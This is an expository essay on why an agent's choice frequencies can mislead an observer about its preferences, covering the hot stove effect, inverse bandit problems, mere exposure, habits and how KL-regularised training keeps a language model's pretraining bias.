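An observer who fits the softmax rule and knows the temperature will mistake the whole expression in square brackets for the difference in utility, when only the first term is that difference. The second term is a penalty proportional to the variance, which is how economists often represent risk aversion. With α at 0.5 and T at one sixth, the true difference is 0.5 in favor of the risky option and the penalty is 1, so the observer infers a difference of 0.5 in favor of the safe option. The agent takes the risky option only about 5% of the time. An observer who also sees the payoffs can try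 to allow for the learning, but the choice frequencies alone fit a risk-averse agent just as well.

### What agents miss when they only learn by trying

Eiser, Fazio and colleagues (2003), in *Connectionist simulation of attitude learning*, isolated this effect by training small neural networks on a game in which they ate or avoided beans. The beans varied in shape and number of speckles. There were 18 good kinds, which added energy, and 18 bad kinds, which took it away. The network ate a bean if its output was above a threshold. In one version, the training algorithm corrected the network after every bean. In another, it corrected the network only after the network ate one, since an agent that avoids a bean doesn't find out whether it was good.

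With feedback on every bean, the networks classified all 36 kinds correctly. With feedback only after eating, they recognised an average of 17.5 of the 18 bad kinds but only 12.6 of the 18 good ones. People who played a version of the game with the same restriction also did much worse on good beans than on bad ones. The restriction on feedback is enough to produce this pattern, because the networks showed it without any tendency to be more strongly affected by bad events, as people might be.

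The networks' errors also spread to new beans. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated kinds that had never appeared in training at 0.42 on average, compared with 0.53 for the networks that received full feedback. An observer could therefore see a network refuse a kind of bean it had never encountered. In a third version, the algorithm treated each avoided bean as weak evidence that the bean was bad, to imitate the relief an animal may feel after escaping something it fears. Avoided beans then got lower ratings although the network had learned nothing new about them. If real agents work like this, the strength of a dislike is also a poor guide to how much experience it is based on.

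A bad first impression can look like a settled dislike, even without a bad experience. In *Preference Discovery*, Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019) had 646 people play an online game in which they spent a budget on bread and ten made-up fruits. Bread was always available and worth 65 points. Each fruit had a fixed value between 50 and 80 points and appeared only in some rounds. Players began with a guess about each fruit's value, which was off by as much as 25 points in some groups and 49 in others. Buying one unit of a fruit replaced the guess with the true value.

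Only half of the players who had twenty rounds ever tried everything, and three quarters bought nothing new in the last five rounds. The starting guesses were right on average. By the last round, players undervalued the fruits they hadn't tried by about 15 points on average, because they had tried most of the fruits that looked good and corrected those guesses. About a third of the players had tried every fruit that looked better than bread but had missed at least one that was better. If players also consider that trying a fruit could help them in later rounds, only 12% had run out of fruits worth trying and still missed a better one. The losses were small in this game, since players earned about 95% of the possible points in the last round. Delaney and colleagues expect bigger losses for choices such as houses and jobs, which people can't easily sample.

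This is a problem for anyone who takes consistency as a sign of a real preference. After the first few rounds, which give little chance to contradict an earlier choice, players reversed themselves less and less often. An observer who relies on the weak axiom would therefore trust the late rounds more than the early ones, but a player's late choices can be consistent either because she knows what she likes or because she has stopped trying other options.

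### Making the agent try again

An experimenter can separate these explanations by making the agent sample the option again and then letting it choose freely. An agent that avoided the option because of a mistaken belief should start choosing it again after enough new experience, while one that dislikes what the option actually delivers should keep avoiding it.

In the case with payoffs of +3 and −1, take an agent that got −1 on its first trial and left. If we make it take the risky option ten more times, and it then judges by the average of all eleven payoffs, it will return with a probability of about 94%. Now take a second agent with an identical record that feels a loss of 1 as strongly as a gain of 4, so that the risky option really is worth less than nothing to it. After ten forced trials, it will still avoid the option with a probability of about 83%. A single forced trial would be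 much less useful, because only half of the agents that had merely been unlucky would return.

Friends and bosses often run this test without meaning to. In *Hot Stove Effect*, a summary of his research, Denrell notes that they get people to do things they would otherwise have avoided. Copying strangers can have a similar effect. In simulations and in experiments with 585 people, Toyokawa and Gaissmaier found that a moderate tendency to follow the majority could make people more willing to take a worthwhile risky option, even when many of them had learned to avoid it.

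Trying an avoided option a few times may not be enough to correct a mistaken dislike. In their second set of simulations, Eiser and colleagues added random variation to the networks' actions, so that a network sometimes ate a bean it rated as bad. The networks still recognised only 12.6 of the 18 good kinds, because a network learns about whole regions of shapes and speckles at once and a few good beans weren't enough to change its rating of a region. When the researchers added a constant push toward eating, the networks recognised all 18. But this kind of test can be dangerous for an agent that is right to avoid something. With feedback only after eating, nine runs with the push ended early because the network ran out of energy before it had learned which beans were bad, which never happened without the push.

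A safer version is to show the agent what the other option would have paid. Denrell's 2007 model implies that this makes agents take more risks, and he notes that experiments agree. But it doesn't always remove the problem. *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* reports an experiment in which an option became better or worse over time. When people saw only the payoffs of the options they chose, 44% of choices late in the task were the best available if the option had improved, compared with 67% if it had declined. When people saw both payoffs, the figures were 52% and 64%. The missing information seems to account for only about half of the difference. People were slow to return to an improved option even when they could see the improvement, so continued avoidance doesn't prove that an agent dislikes the option.

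Taste aversion is harder still, because the bad experience may have changed the taste itself. In his later account, *Conditioned Taste Aversions*, Garcia wrote that a single pairing of sweetness and nausea gives rats "a general distaste for sweet". If saccharin now makes a rat feel sick, every forced drink is another bad experience, and the rat may go on refusing a harmless drink because of one session. An observer who concludes that this rat dislikes saccharin is right about the rat as it is now, but would be wrong to expect the same of its littermates or to suppose that the rat had always disliked saccharin. Unlearned avoidance could also survive the test, so the result wouldn't distinguish it from a learned dislike.

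## Can an observer allow for an agent that is still learning?

The hot stove effect misleads observers who assume that an agent already knows what its options are worth. An observer who knows how the agent learns can sometimes do better, because when an agent gives up on an option depends on how bad it seemed.

Researchers study this with bandit problems, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. An agent faces several machines with different average payoffs, which it can learn only by playing them. On each round, it must choose between the machine that looks best so far and another that may turn out to be better. Its regret is the amount it would have earned by always playing the best machine, minus the amount it actually earned. A learning rule is no-regret if the average regret per round shrinks toward zero over time.

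### What the counts mean under different learning rules

The simplest rule, epsilon-greedy, picks the option with the best average so far, except on a small share of rounds (epsilon) when it picks at random. With two options and an epsilon of 10%, an agent that has found the better option still picks the other one 5% of the time. It does this whether the other option is slightly worse or disastrous, because those picks are deliberate random trials. An observer can tell from the count which option looks better to the agent, but not by how much.

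Under Thompson sampling, how much the agent explores depends on how uncertain it is. The agent keeps a range of plausible values for each option, draws one value at random from each range, and picks the option with the highest draw. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) explain in *Learning from a Bandit Learner* that the agent therefore picks each option with a probability equal to the probability it assigns to that option being the best. Suppose its belief about the gap between two options is a bell curve centred on 0.5. If the standard deviation is 1, it picks the better-looking option 69% of the time. If more experience narrows the standard deviation to 0.25, it picks that option 98% of the time, although its estimate of the gap is the same.

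An agent that uses an upper-confidence rule gives each option a score, made up of the average payoff so far and a bonus for uncertainty, and picks the highest score. In the version that Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, study, payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the bonus is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\log T}{n}},$$

where T is the total number of rounds, n is the number of times the agent has tried the option, and the logarithm is natural. The agent keeps returning to a worse option until its bonus has shrunk to about the size of the gap Δ, which takes roughly 2 log T / Δ² tries. (This ignores the bonus of the better option, which is small because the agent tries it so often.)

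Suppose two agents each play 10,000 rounds with two options. One picks its worse option 184 times and the other picks its worse option 46 times. If both use the upper-confidence rule, the gaps in value between their options are about 0.32 and 0.63. The second gap is twice the first because the number of times an agent picks the worse option is inversely proportional to the square of the gap. Under the softmax rule at temperature 1, the same counts give gaps of 3.98 and 5.38, a ratio of 1.35. Changing the temperature would scale both softmax gaps equally, so it would not make the two rules' estimates agree.

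Softmax also goes wrong when the record gets longer. If the first agent planned for a million rounds instead of 10,000, it would pick the worse option about 276 times, or 0.03% of the time instead of 1.8%. The gap estimated with softmax would more than double, from 3.98 to 8.19, although the payoffs are the same.

Animals often follow another pattern, the matching law. The psychologist Richard Herrnstein reported in 1961 that pigeons pecking at two keys divided their pecks roughly in proportion to the food they got from each. If B is the number of pecks at a key and R is the number of rewards from it, then

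$$\frac{B_1}{B_2} = \frac{R_1}{R_2}.$$

Under the matching law, a pigeon that pecks the first key 80% of the time gets about 80% of its food there. Both keys therefore give about the same amount of food per peck, so an observer would be wrong to infer that a peck at the first key is worth more. This could happen because food became available at varying intervals and stayed available until the pigeon pecked, which made a key more likely to give food if the pigeon had neglected it for a while. On two slot machines with different fixed odds, an agent could only satisfy the matching law by playing one machine all the time.

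| Rule the observer assumes | 184 picks in 10,000 | 46 picks in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Upper-confidence | gap of 0.32 | gap of 0.63 |
| Softmax, temperature 1 | gap of 3.98 | gap of 5.38 |
| Epsilon-greedy | random trials on 3.7% of rounds, gap unknown | random trials on 0.9% of rounds, gap unknown |
| Thompson sampling | on average, a 1.8% probability that this option is best | on average, a 0.5% probability that this option is best |
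| Matching law | 1.8% of all rewards came from this option | 0.5% of all rewards came from this option |

The preferences an observer infers depend on which exploration rule it assumes the agent follows, and the choice counts alone don't show which rule is right. The order of the choices helps a little, because an epsilon-greedy agent tries the worse option at a steady rate, while an upper-confidence agent does so mostly near the start.

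### Estimating payoffs from the order of choices

Most research on bandits is about finding good learning rules, and *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (2025) notes that the inverse problem has received much less attention. In the inverse problem, an observer sees which options an agent picks, but not their rewards, and tries to infer those rewards.

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies how a robot could help a person who is still finding out what they like. In each round, the person suggests an option, the robot decides which option to take, and the person experiences the payoff. The robot sees the suggestions but not the payoffs. It assumes the person learns by a particular rule, and uses that rule to estimate the payoffs or to choose for the person.

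If the person already knows the options and only makes occasional random mistakes, the robot can choose whatever the person has suggested most often. Its expected total loss then stays below a fixed limit, however long the game lasts. But this strategy can fail permanently if the person is still learning. In one example, the person knows what one option is worth, has to learn about the other, and always suggests the one that looks better so far. If the unknown option starts badly, the hot stove effect can leave the person and the robot stuck on the known one, while the robot counts every repeated suggestion as further evidence that the known option is better.

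Chan and colleagues also ran simulations in which a person chose among four options, each paying 1 or 0, and learned by one of five rules. In one test, an observer estimated the payoffs from five choices. When the observer wrongly assumed that the person already knew the options, its estimates for three of the five rules were worse than if it had seen no choices. When it assumed the correct rule, seeing the choices improved its estimates for all five rules, though only very slightly for two of them.

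In games of 50 rounds, a robot with the correct model of an epsilon-greedy learner raised the total payoff by about 2.1. A robot that treated the same learner as already well informed lowered it by about 4.0, and one that treated the learner as using Thompson sampling lowered it by about 2.2. So a robot that allows for learning can still lower the payoff if it assumes the wrong learning rule. The wrong rule doesn't always do harm, though, since a robot trained to help epsilon-greedy learners also helped three of the four other kinds of learner.

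One of the easiest learners to help performed poorly on its own. It follows a rule called win-stay-lose-shift, repeating a choice after a payoff of 1 and switching after a payoff of 0, so each choice reveals the payoff before it. With the robot's help, this learner's regret fell to 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted rule.

An observer who only counts choices would miss the information in their order. Suppose a win-stay-lose-shift agent has two options that give a reward with probabilities of 80% and 20%. In the long run, it picks the first option 80% of the time. It would do the same if the probabilities were 95% and 80%. But its runs on the first option last five rounds on average in the first case and twenty in the second, so an observer who looks at the order of the choices can tell the two cases apart.

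Guo and colleagues show that the order of choices can also reveal payoffs when the agent is a good learner. Their observer sees a single sequence of choices and knows the agent's exact learning rule and the best option's payoff. From this, the observer estimates the true average payoff of every other option. Without knowing the best option's payoff, the observer can still estimate the gaps between the options' payoffs.

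For an upper-confidence agent, the observer looks at the last time the agent picks a worse option before going back to the best one. The worse option had the higher score at the first of these choices and the best option had it at the second, so their scores must have been nearly equal around then. The difference in average payoffs was therefore close to the difference in bonuses, which the observer can compute from the choice counts. If the last switch came near the end of the game, the agents with 184 and 46 picks would have gaps of about 0.27 and 0.59. These are slightly smaller than the rough formula gave because this method also takes the better option's bonus into account.

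The typical error of this method is roughly proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent tried the option. That is nearly as small as if the observer had seen and averaged every payoff from that option. Guo and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better, so an efficient learner reveals little about the options it rejects. If an upper-confidence agent played 100 million rounds instead of 10,000, it would try a worse option only about twice as many times, and the observer's error would fall by about 30%.

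Needing to know the exact rule seriously limits anyone who studies people or animals. An observer who knows the form of the rule but not the constant in the bonus can still learn the relative sizes of the gaps, such as that one option is twice as far behind the best as another. Knowing only that the agent learns well is much less useful. Many good rules try a worse option a number of times proportional to log T / Δ², but the constant can vary from option to option. Guo and colleagues show that if an observer assumes a single constant, their error may never shrink, however long the record.

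Under some no-regret rules, how often the agent picks the losing option doesn't depend on the size of the gap. One such rule picks at random for a fixed period and then commits to the option with the best average. If this period lasts 464 of the 10,000 rounds, the losing option gets about 232 picks whatever the payoffs are. An observer who applied the upper-confidence formula would therefore estimate a gap of about 0.28 every time.

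### What an observer can learn without the exact rule

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what an observer can infer from an agent's choices when they know only that the agent has no regret in the long run. In general, the observer can only learn which option is best. The proof uses an agent that picks the same option every time. This agent has no regret whether the other options are worthless or just as good as the one it picks. No amount of data can distinguish these cases, because the agent never tries anything else.

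They get a more positive result for an agent that follows the softmax rule at a known temperature while its estimates approach the true payoffs. The early choices may be misleading, but they make up a shrinking share of the record, and an observer can eventually infer the payoff gaps between all the options from the frequencies. This works because a softmax agent keeps choosing worse options even after it has learned their payoffs. The result also assumes that the agent's estimates become accurate, which excludes agents caught by the hot stove effect.

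Petriconi and colleagues allow the agent's estimates to be wrong, and they don't require the observer to know the exact rule the agent follows. They try to recover how large the agent *believes* the payoff gaps between the options are, rather than the true payoffs. The observer sees the sequence of choices and has an estimate of how likely the agent was to pick each option on each round. The researchers assume that the agent chooses at random, with probabilities that depend on its current estimates and its uncertainty, as in Thompson sampling. The observer must also know how uncertain the agent was at the start and how much the payoffs vary.

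If the payoffs are normally distributed, the agent's uncertainty about an option depends on how often it has tried that option but not on the payoffs it received, so the observer can work out the uncertainty without seeing them. Suppose a Thompson sampling agent has two options, and its initial beliefs about each option and the payoffs themselves both have a standard deviation of 1. If it has tried each option 9 times and now picks A with a probability of 80%, it believes that A is better by about 0.38. If it has tried each option 99 times, the same 80% means it believes that A is better by only about 0.12.

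With more options, Thompson sampling has no such simple formula. Petriconi and colleagues substitute a similar rule that can be reversed. They prove that the error stays small if the agent's estimates and choice probabilities are close to those of the substitute rule.

A bigger difficulty is estimating the agent's choice probabilities, since it makes only one choice per round. One solution is to study agents that update their beliefs only after a batch of, say, 500 choices, so that the frequencies within a batch approximate the probabilities. Even then, the method becomes unreliable when the agent picks one option nearly all the time, because a small error in the probability can produce a large error in the estimated gap between the options.

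Their tests were all simulations. For Thompson sampling and other rules that differ from their substitute, they gave the method the exact probabilities. They also counted only rounds on which the agent picked something other than its usual favorite and had at least a 40% chance of picking each of the two. The results support the idea that the observer needn't know the exact rule, but they don't show that the method would work on an ordinary record of someone's choices.

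### Beliefs about payoffs and the value of payoffs

Suppose an agent has had bad luck with a good option and now avoids it. An observer who wants to predict its next choice needs the gap between the payoffs the agent believes the options have, but an observer who wants to help the agent needs the gap between the true payoffs.

Neither number measures how much the agent values what the options deliver. In the models, a payoff is a single number that the agent wants to maximise, but a real slot machine pays coins. The gap that drives the agent's choices is the number of extra coins it expects times the value it puts on each one. As with the prize in the box, the observer has to know either the belief or the value to infer the other.

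If the observer knows an agent's values, the agent's choices can reveal its beliefs. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that chooses between two treatments and switches when their expected utilities are equal. Suppose the stronger treatment always has a side effect, and the agent stops choosing it once the side effect is a fifth as bad as a cure is good. The agent must believe that the stronger treatment cures 20 percentage points more patients.

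When the observer knows neither, the results are harder to interpret. *Inverse Contextual Bandits* (Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2021) used American liver transplant records from 1995 to 2020 to estimate how doctors' beliefs about good matches had changed. Its method uses data on which patient received each organ, along with eight features such as the patient's age and blood test results. It assumes that doctors judge matches by a weighted sum of these features, and that the weights change as doctors learn. In simulations, the better of the method's two versions estimated these changing beliefs more accurately than ordinary inverse reinforcement learning for all seven kinds of agent tested.

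In the real records, the estimated weights on two blood measures, creatinine and INR, rose during the 2000s, fell toward the end of the decade and rose again after 2015. These shifts fit the policy changes of the period well, although the method had no information about them. In 2002, a new score for the severity of liver disease gave both measures a lot of weight. Exceptions to the score later became more common and were capped in 2015. But the weights would change in the same way if doctors had learned something about which transplants succeed, had come to care about different outcomes, or were just following new rules. Hüyük and colleagues say their method describes how an agent is effectively behaving, and they don't claim that it identifies the agent's real intentions.

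Online advertising auctions are an easier case, because the observer can see what each choice delivers. Advertisers bid repeatedly for space next to search results and pay when someone clicks. Economists traditionally infer what a click is worth to an advertiser by assuming that every advertiser is already bidding as well as it can, given the others' bids. However, *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that real bids often cycle and look as if they come from learning algorithms. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) assumes only that the advertiser has low regret, meaning that no fixed bid would have done much better than its actual bids.

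Suppose an advertiser's bids won 100 clicks for $50. A higher fixed bid would have won 150 clicks for $100, and a lower one would have won 40 clicks for $5. If the advertiser has no regret about the higher bid, the 50 extra clicks weren't worth the extra $50, so a click is worth at most $1. If it has no regret about the lower bid, the 60 clicks it would have lost were worth at least the $45 it would have saved, so a click is worth at least 75 cents. This gives the observer a range of 75 cents to $1, which widens if they allow for some regret. *Learning and Trust in Auction Markets* (2017) confirms that, in general, this approach can't determine a single value for a learner.

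The observer knows what the other bids would have delivered, so the method avoids the problem of the agent that always picks the same option. The only unknown is what a click is worth to the advertiser. The advertiser doesn't need correct beliefs about its rivals, but it does need to have learned reasonably well.

*An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (Nisan and Noti, 2016) tested this with 120 people, who bid in groups of five through 1,500 simulated auctions. The researchers randomly assigned each player a value of between 21 and 45 coins per click, so they could compare their estimates with the true values. They discarded the first half of each game as a learning phase, then estimated each player's value as the one that gave the player's remaining bids the least regret. The overall errors were about 23% in one auction format and 26% in the other. These were no larger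 than the errors of traditional methods, though in the first format the average of a player's bids was just as accurate.

The errors were much larger for players with low values. Players with the highest value earned within 6% of what the best fixed bid would have given them, while those with the lowest value earned less than half of what theirs would have. The low-value players kept bidding too much, perhaps because they were frustrated at always getting the worst positions. In the format that search engines commonly use, the method overestimated the lowest value by 37% on average, so a value of 21 coins would be estimated at about 29. These players had had 750 auctions to learn before the estimation began, so an observer can't explain their overbidding by inexperience.

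## Does repeated exposure show up as a preference?

An agent learns from experience how rewarding its options are, but experience can also make an option familiar or make choosing it a habit. Either could lead the agent to choose the option more often, which an observer may mistake for a stronger preference.

"Exposure" can mean three things. The option may have been offered more often while the observer was watching. The agent may have met it more often in the past. Or, if the agent is a machine that learned from human text, people may have chosen the option more often in that text. The observer can correct for the first by comparing how often the agent chose the option with how often it was offered. A long history with an option is harder to correct for, because it may have changed what the agent wants.

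### Options that are usually on the menu

Suppose a woman eats lunch in the same canteen on 100 days. Soup is always available. On 80 days the alternative is a sandwich, and she takes the soup 60 times. On the other 20 days the alternative is curry, and she takes the curry 16 times.

| Dish | Days on the menu | Times picked | Rate per offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup | 100 | 64 | 64% |
| Sandwich | 80 | 20 | 25% |
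| Curry | 20 | 16 | 80% |

Curry has the lowest total count, although she picked it four times out of five when it was offered. The last column corrects this by showing how often she chose each dish as a share of the times it was offered.

The rate per offer still depends on the other options. If the canteen served rice only on days when the alternative was stale bread, she might take the rice 95% of the time, but that wouldn't show that she prefers rice to curry, which was offered alongside soup. It's safer to compare dishes that were offered together, and to compare other pairs through a dish that was offered with both. She chose curry over soup 4 to 1 and soup over the sandwich 3 to 1, so under the softmax rule she should choose curry over the sandwich 12 to 1, or about 92% of the time.

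All this assumes the observer knows what was on the menu. PrefGraph's *Identification and Failure Modes*, a guide to problems in revealed-preference data, lists several ways to get this wrong. Shop records may show a price for an item that has sold out, so the observer thinks customers rejected something they couldn't have bought. Analysts of online shopping sometimes treat everything a customer viewed before buying as the menu, but viewing an item is already a choice. A customer who looks at only a few items will then seem very consistent, whatever she prefers.

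Recommendation systems cause a worse problem, because they build the menu from the user's earlier choices. If a service never shows a product, you can't tell from its records whether the user would have liked it. Even the acceptance rate per offer can mislead, because the service picks when to make the offers. Suppose a film service offers horror films only on Friday nights, when a particular user is most likely to want one, and she accepts half of them. She might accept far fewer on a Monday morning. An experimenter can avoid this by drawing the menus at random.

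### Does familiarity create a preference?

In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc argued that people come to like things more just by encountering them repeatedly, which psychologists call the mere-exposure effect. According to Simply Psychology's *Mere Exposure Effect*, he drew on evidence linking how often words occur to how people evaluate them, contact between people to attraction, and familiarity with music to liking it. But liking could also lead to exposure, since people presumably spend more time with those they already like. To rule this out, experimenters show people neutral items different numbers of times and then ask for ratings. Because the experimenters choose how often each item appears, its frequency doesn't depend on how much people already liked it.

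*A re-examination of the mere exposure effect* (Montoya, Horton and colleagues, 2017) combined 268 estimates from 81 articles of how ratings change with exposure. On average, ratings rose with repetition at first and then fell, in an inverted U. This pattern appeared for things people saw but not for things they heard. It also appeared when people rated the items after seeing them all. So twenty extra exposures might make an option more or less popular, depending on how familiar it already was. The rise is steepest over the first few exposures, which suggests that an observer should worry most about exposure effects when one of the options is new to the agent.

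Psychologists disagree about why ratings rise. Familiar things are easier to take in, and people may find that ease pleasant or mistake it for liking. People may also start out wary of anything new and relax when nothing bad happens, or they may reason that something they meet so often is probably safe. Exposure has created a new preference if the ease is pleasant, but it may only have uncovered an existing one if wariness fades.

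In *Do hens suffer in battery cages?*, Dawkins (1977) let hens choose between a battery cage and an outside run. The hens clearly preferred the run, but their choices depended strongly on the housing they were used to. Hens that had been living outside consistently chose the run. Dawkins reports that hens from battery cages also came to prefer it, but only "once initial unfamiliarity with the run has been overcome". An observer who recorded only the first few choices of the caged hens would have underestimated how much they wanted to be outside.

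The caged hens are more informative than the outdoor hens, which might have chosen the run because they liked it or because they knew it. If only familiarity mattered, the caged hens should have kept choosing the cage, where they had spent far more time. Their switch to the run suggests that they already preferred it but were at first put off by its unfamiliarity. But time in the run may instead have changed their tastes. One could test this by giving outdoor hens plenty of experience of cages and seeing whether they start to choose the cage more often. Either way, the later choices seem the better guide for a farmer choosing permanent housing, because the hens will have time to get used to whichever housing the farmer picks.

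Dawkins also found no preference between the battery cage and a large indoor pen. She suggests that the hens may not have regarded the two as different enough to choose between, so the result may not mean that they were indifferent to space. To find out how strongly hens wanted the outside run, she made them choose between it and food or the company of other hens.

There is better evidence that *choosing* something can create a preference for it. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* (Hornsby and Love, 2020) reviews experiments in which people rate items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and rate everything again. People tend to rate the chosen item higher the second time and the rejected one lower. Critics pointed out that the first ratings are noisy. Someone who gives two snacks the same score may already like one slightly more,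 and if she then chooses it and rates it higher, she has only corrected the first score.

Later experiments dealt with this objection. In one, people chose between two hidden holiday destinations by pressing a key, and saw what they had picked only afterwards. Their ratings still shifted toward the destination they had picked, even though chance had determined the outcome. In another experiment, Hornsby and Love had people vote for one of two candidates on trivial grounds, such as whether the candidate liked cats or dogs. The voters were more likely to agree with a political belief their candidate revealed later, whether left-wing or right-wing.

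Hornsby and Love also modeled an agent that adjusts its preferences to fit its last choice. The agent began with no preference between two kinds of option. After some early choices happened to favor one kind, it developed a strong preference for that kind and kept choosing it. An observer who saw only the later choices could correctly infer that preference, but it wouldn't explain how the choices began.

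They also cite a study of 283,000 British shoppers, who became more likely to repeat a choice the more often they had already repeated it. This fits the same idea, but pooled records can show such a pattern even if no individual shopper changes. Suppose half of all shoppers repeat their last choice 90% of the time and the rest 50% of the time, regardless of their earlier choices. The overall rate is 70%. Among shoppers who have just repeated a choice three times in a row, it is 84%, because most of them belong to the 90% group. The holiday experiment avoids this problem because the choices were assigned at random, so it seems stronger evidence that choosing changes what people like.

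### When an action becomes a habit

Repetition can also turn an action into a habit, which a familiar situation triggers whether or not the agent still wants the result. If a rat has pressed a lever 500 times for food, that count doesn't show whether it now presses because it wants the food or simply because it is in the box with the lever.

In 1981 Adams and Dickinson published a way to find out, the outcome-devaluation test. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, describe the usual procedure:

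1. The experimenter trains a hungry rat to press a lever for food pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenter makes the pellets worthless to the rat, either by letting it eat its fill or by pairing the pellets with a drug that causes nausea.
3. The experimenter puts the rat back with the lever, which no longer delivers anything, and counts the presses.

The lever must give no pellets during the test, because otherwise the rat could learn that pressing now brings something unpleasant and stop for that reason. Without pellets, it can adjust its pressing only by combining two things it already knows: that the lever brings pellets, and that it no longer wants them.

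After moderate training, rats press a lever less for food that has lost its value than for food that hasn't. But Adams and others working with Dickinson found that rats keep pressing for the devalued food after extensive training. An observer who sees more presses becomes more confident that the rat wants the food, but the extra pressing may make the rat's behaviour depend less on whether it wants the food.

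Different actions by the same animal can even suggest different preferences. *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training* reports that, after long training, mice kept pressing a lever for a reward that had lost its value, but their licking and how often they checked the place where the reward arrived still depended on its value. An observer who counted only lever presses would conclude that the mice wanted the reward as much as ever, and would miss the change that their licking showed.

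Dickinson argued that habits form because a well-trained animal no longer experiences the link between how much it presses a lever and how much reward it gets, so the amount of training may not be what matters. A rat that always presses at the same high rate never finds out what happens when it presses less. Limited training can produce the same effect if the reward depends only weakly on the rate of pressing. An observer would therefore want to know how strongly the reward depended on the rate of the action, as well as how many times the agent performed it.

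De Wit and colleagues also mention that rats given a choice between two responses during training remained sensitive to the value of the outcome, even after extensive training. Habit may therefore be a bigger problem for counts of a single repeated action than for records in which the agent regularly picks between options.

The effect of overtraining has proved hard to reproduce in people. De Wit and colleagues report five failed attempts. In one, 74 students learned to press a foot pedal to avoid a mild electric shock to the wrist on the same side. Some had two training trials with each signal, and others had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the student that no more shocks would come there. If training builds habits, the students with more practice should have kept pressing the pedal on that side more often, but they didn't. The other attempts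 used unpleasant noise, points or snacks, with up to three days of training, and also found no effect of extra training.

The two experiments with snacks tried to reproduce the one published success, by Tricomi and colleagues in 2009. In that study, people who had trained for three days kept pressing for a snack after eating their fill of it, while people who had trained for one day cut back. Two other teams have since failed to reproduce this, one of them using a brain scanner as the original study did. These null results don't show that people lack habits, because three days may be too short to form one. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which a new habit took 66 days to form on average.

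In both later attempts, many people kept pressing after just one day of training. The researchers concluded that the task produces habits so quickly that further training makes no difference. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected instead that these people still wanted the snack. They may have planned to eat it later, or thought that collecting more would count as doing well.

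They repeated the experiment with money, so that one of the two outcomes meant a loss. Most of the 107 people they analysed then pressed far less for that outcome, and three days of training made no more difference than one. Thirty-six people adjusted less, but they also rated the losing outcome as more pleasant than the others did, and 24 of them were in the group with less training, against 12 in the group with more. Strong habits should produce the opposite pattern. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues seem to have the better explanation, at least for this task. The result also shows a limitation of the test, since an observer who wants to know whether an agent still wants something must first be sure that the thing has lost its value to that agent.

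Whether people act out of habit can depend on how much time they have and where they are. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite experiments in which people gave a practised response when they had to answer quickly, but chose according to their goals when they had longer. De Wit and colleagues describe a field experiment in which people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate stale popcorn there, but not in a meeting room. A record of how often they ate popcorn at the cinema would predict well whether they would eat it on their next visit, but it would be poor evidence that they liked it.

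Habit also makes consistency weaker evidence of a real preference. According to PrefGraph's guide, a shopper who buys the same basket every week scores high on tests of rational choice, but the score means little because the shopper never had to make a trade-off that could reveal a ranking. The guide suggests checking how many purchases repeat the previous one.

### What a language model starts with

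A language model's exposure comes from learning to predict text that people wrote, before it makes any choices of its own. If people in that text answer a question with A 92% of the time and B 8% of the time, a model that predicts the text accurately will answer in the same proportions, even though nobody has yet rewarded it for choosing A.

Developers then usually train the model further with reinforcement learning, often using rewards from a second model trained to predict which responses people prefer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The penalty keeps the model close to the kinds of responses on which the reward estimates are accurate, and stops it from giving the same high-scoring answer every time.

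Let π₀(y) be the starting probability of response y, π(y) its probability after training, and r(y) its reward. The training looks for the policy that maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one. It is zero if the two policies are the same and positive otherwise, and β sets the size of the penalty for that movement.

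To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(y) and putting the result into the objective gives

$$\beta \ln Z - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}.$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy we choose. The sum in the second term is the distance between π and π*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal. So the best policy is π*, which gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/β).

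For two responses, Z cancels and the odds are

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)} \exp\left(\frac{r(A) - r(B)}{\beta}\right).$$

Suppose the model initially picks A 92% of the time and B 8%, the reward for B is higher by 1, and β is 1. Training divides the starting odds of 11.5 to 1 by e, which leaves about 4.2 to 1, so the model still picks A about 81% of the time. An observer who applies the softmax rule at temperature 1 will infer that A is better by 1.44, even though training gave B the higher reward.

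The softmax rule is the special case in which every response starts out equally likely, so an observer who reads a language model's choice frequencies as softmax utilities is assuming that the model favored no response before reward training. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) credits Ziebart with deriving the softmax case in 2010 and notes that control theorists already had the general form.

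How much of the original leaning survives depends on β. With the same rewards, halving β to 0.5 leaves A at 61%, and halving it again brings A down to 17%. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), as β approaches zero, the model concentrates on the highest-reward responses among those the starting policy could produce. A response that starts with zero probability stays at zero however high its reward. If the two rewards are equal, the odds stay at 92 to 8 for any β, so the model may appear to have a strong preference between two answers that training rewarded equally.

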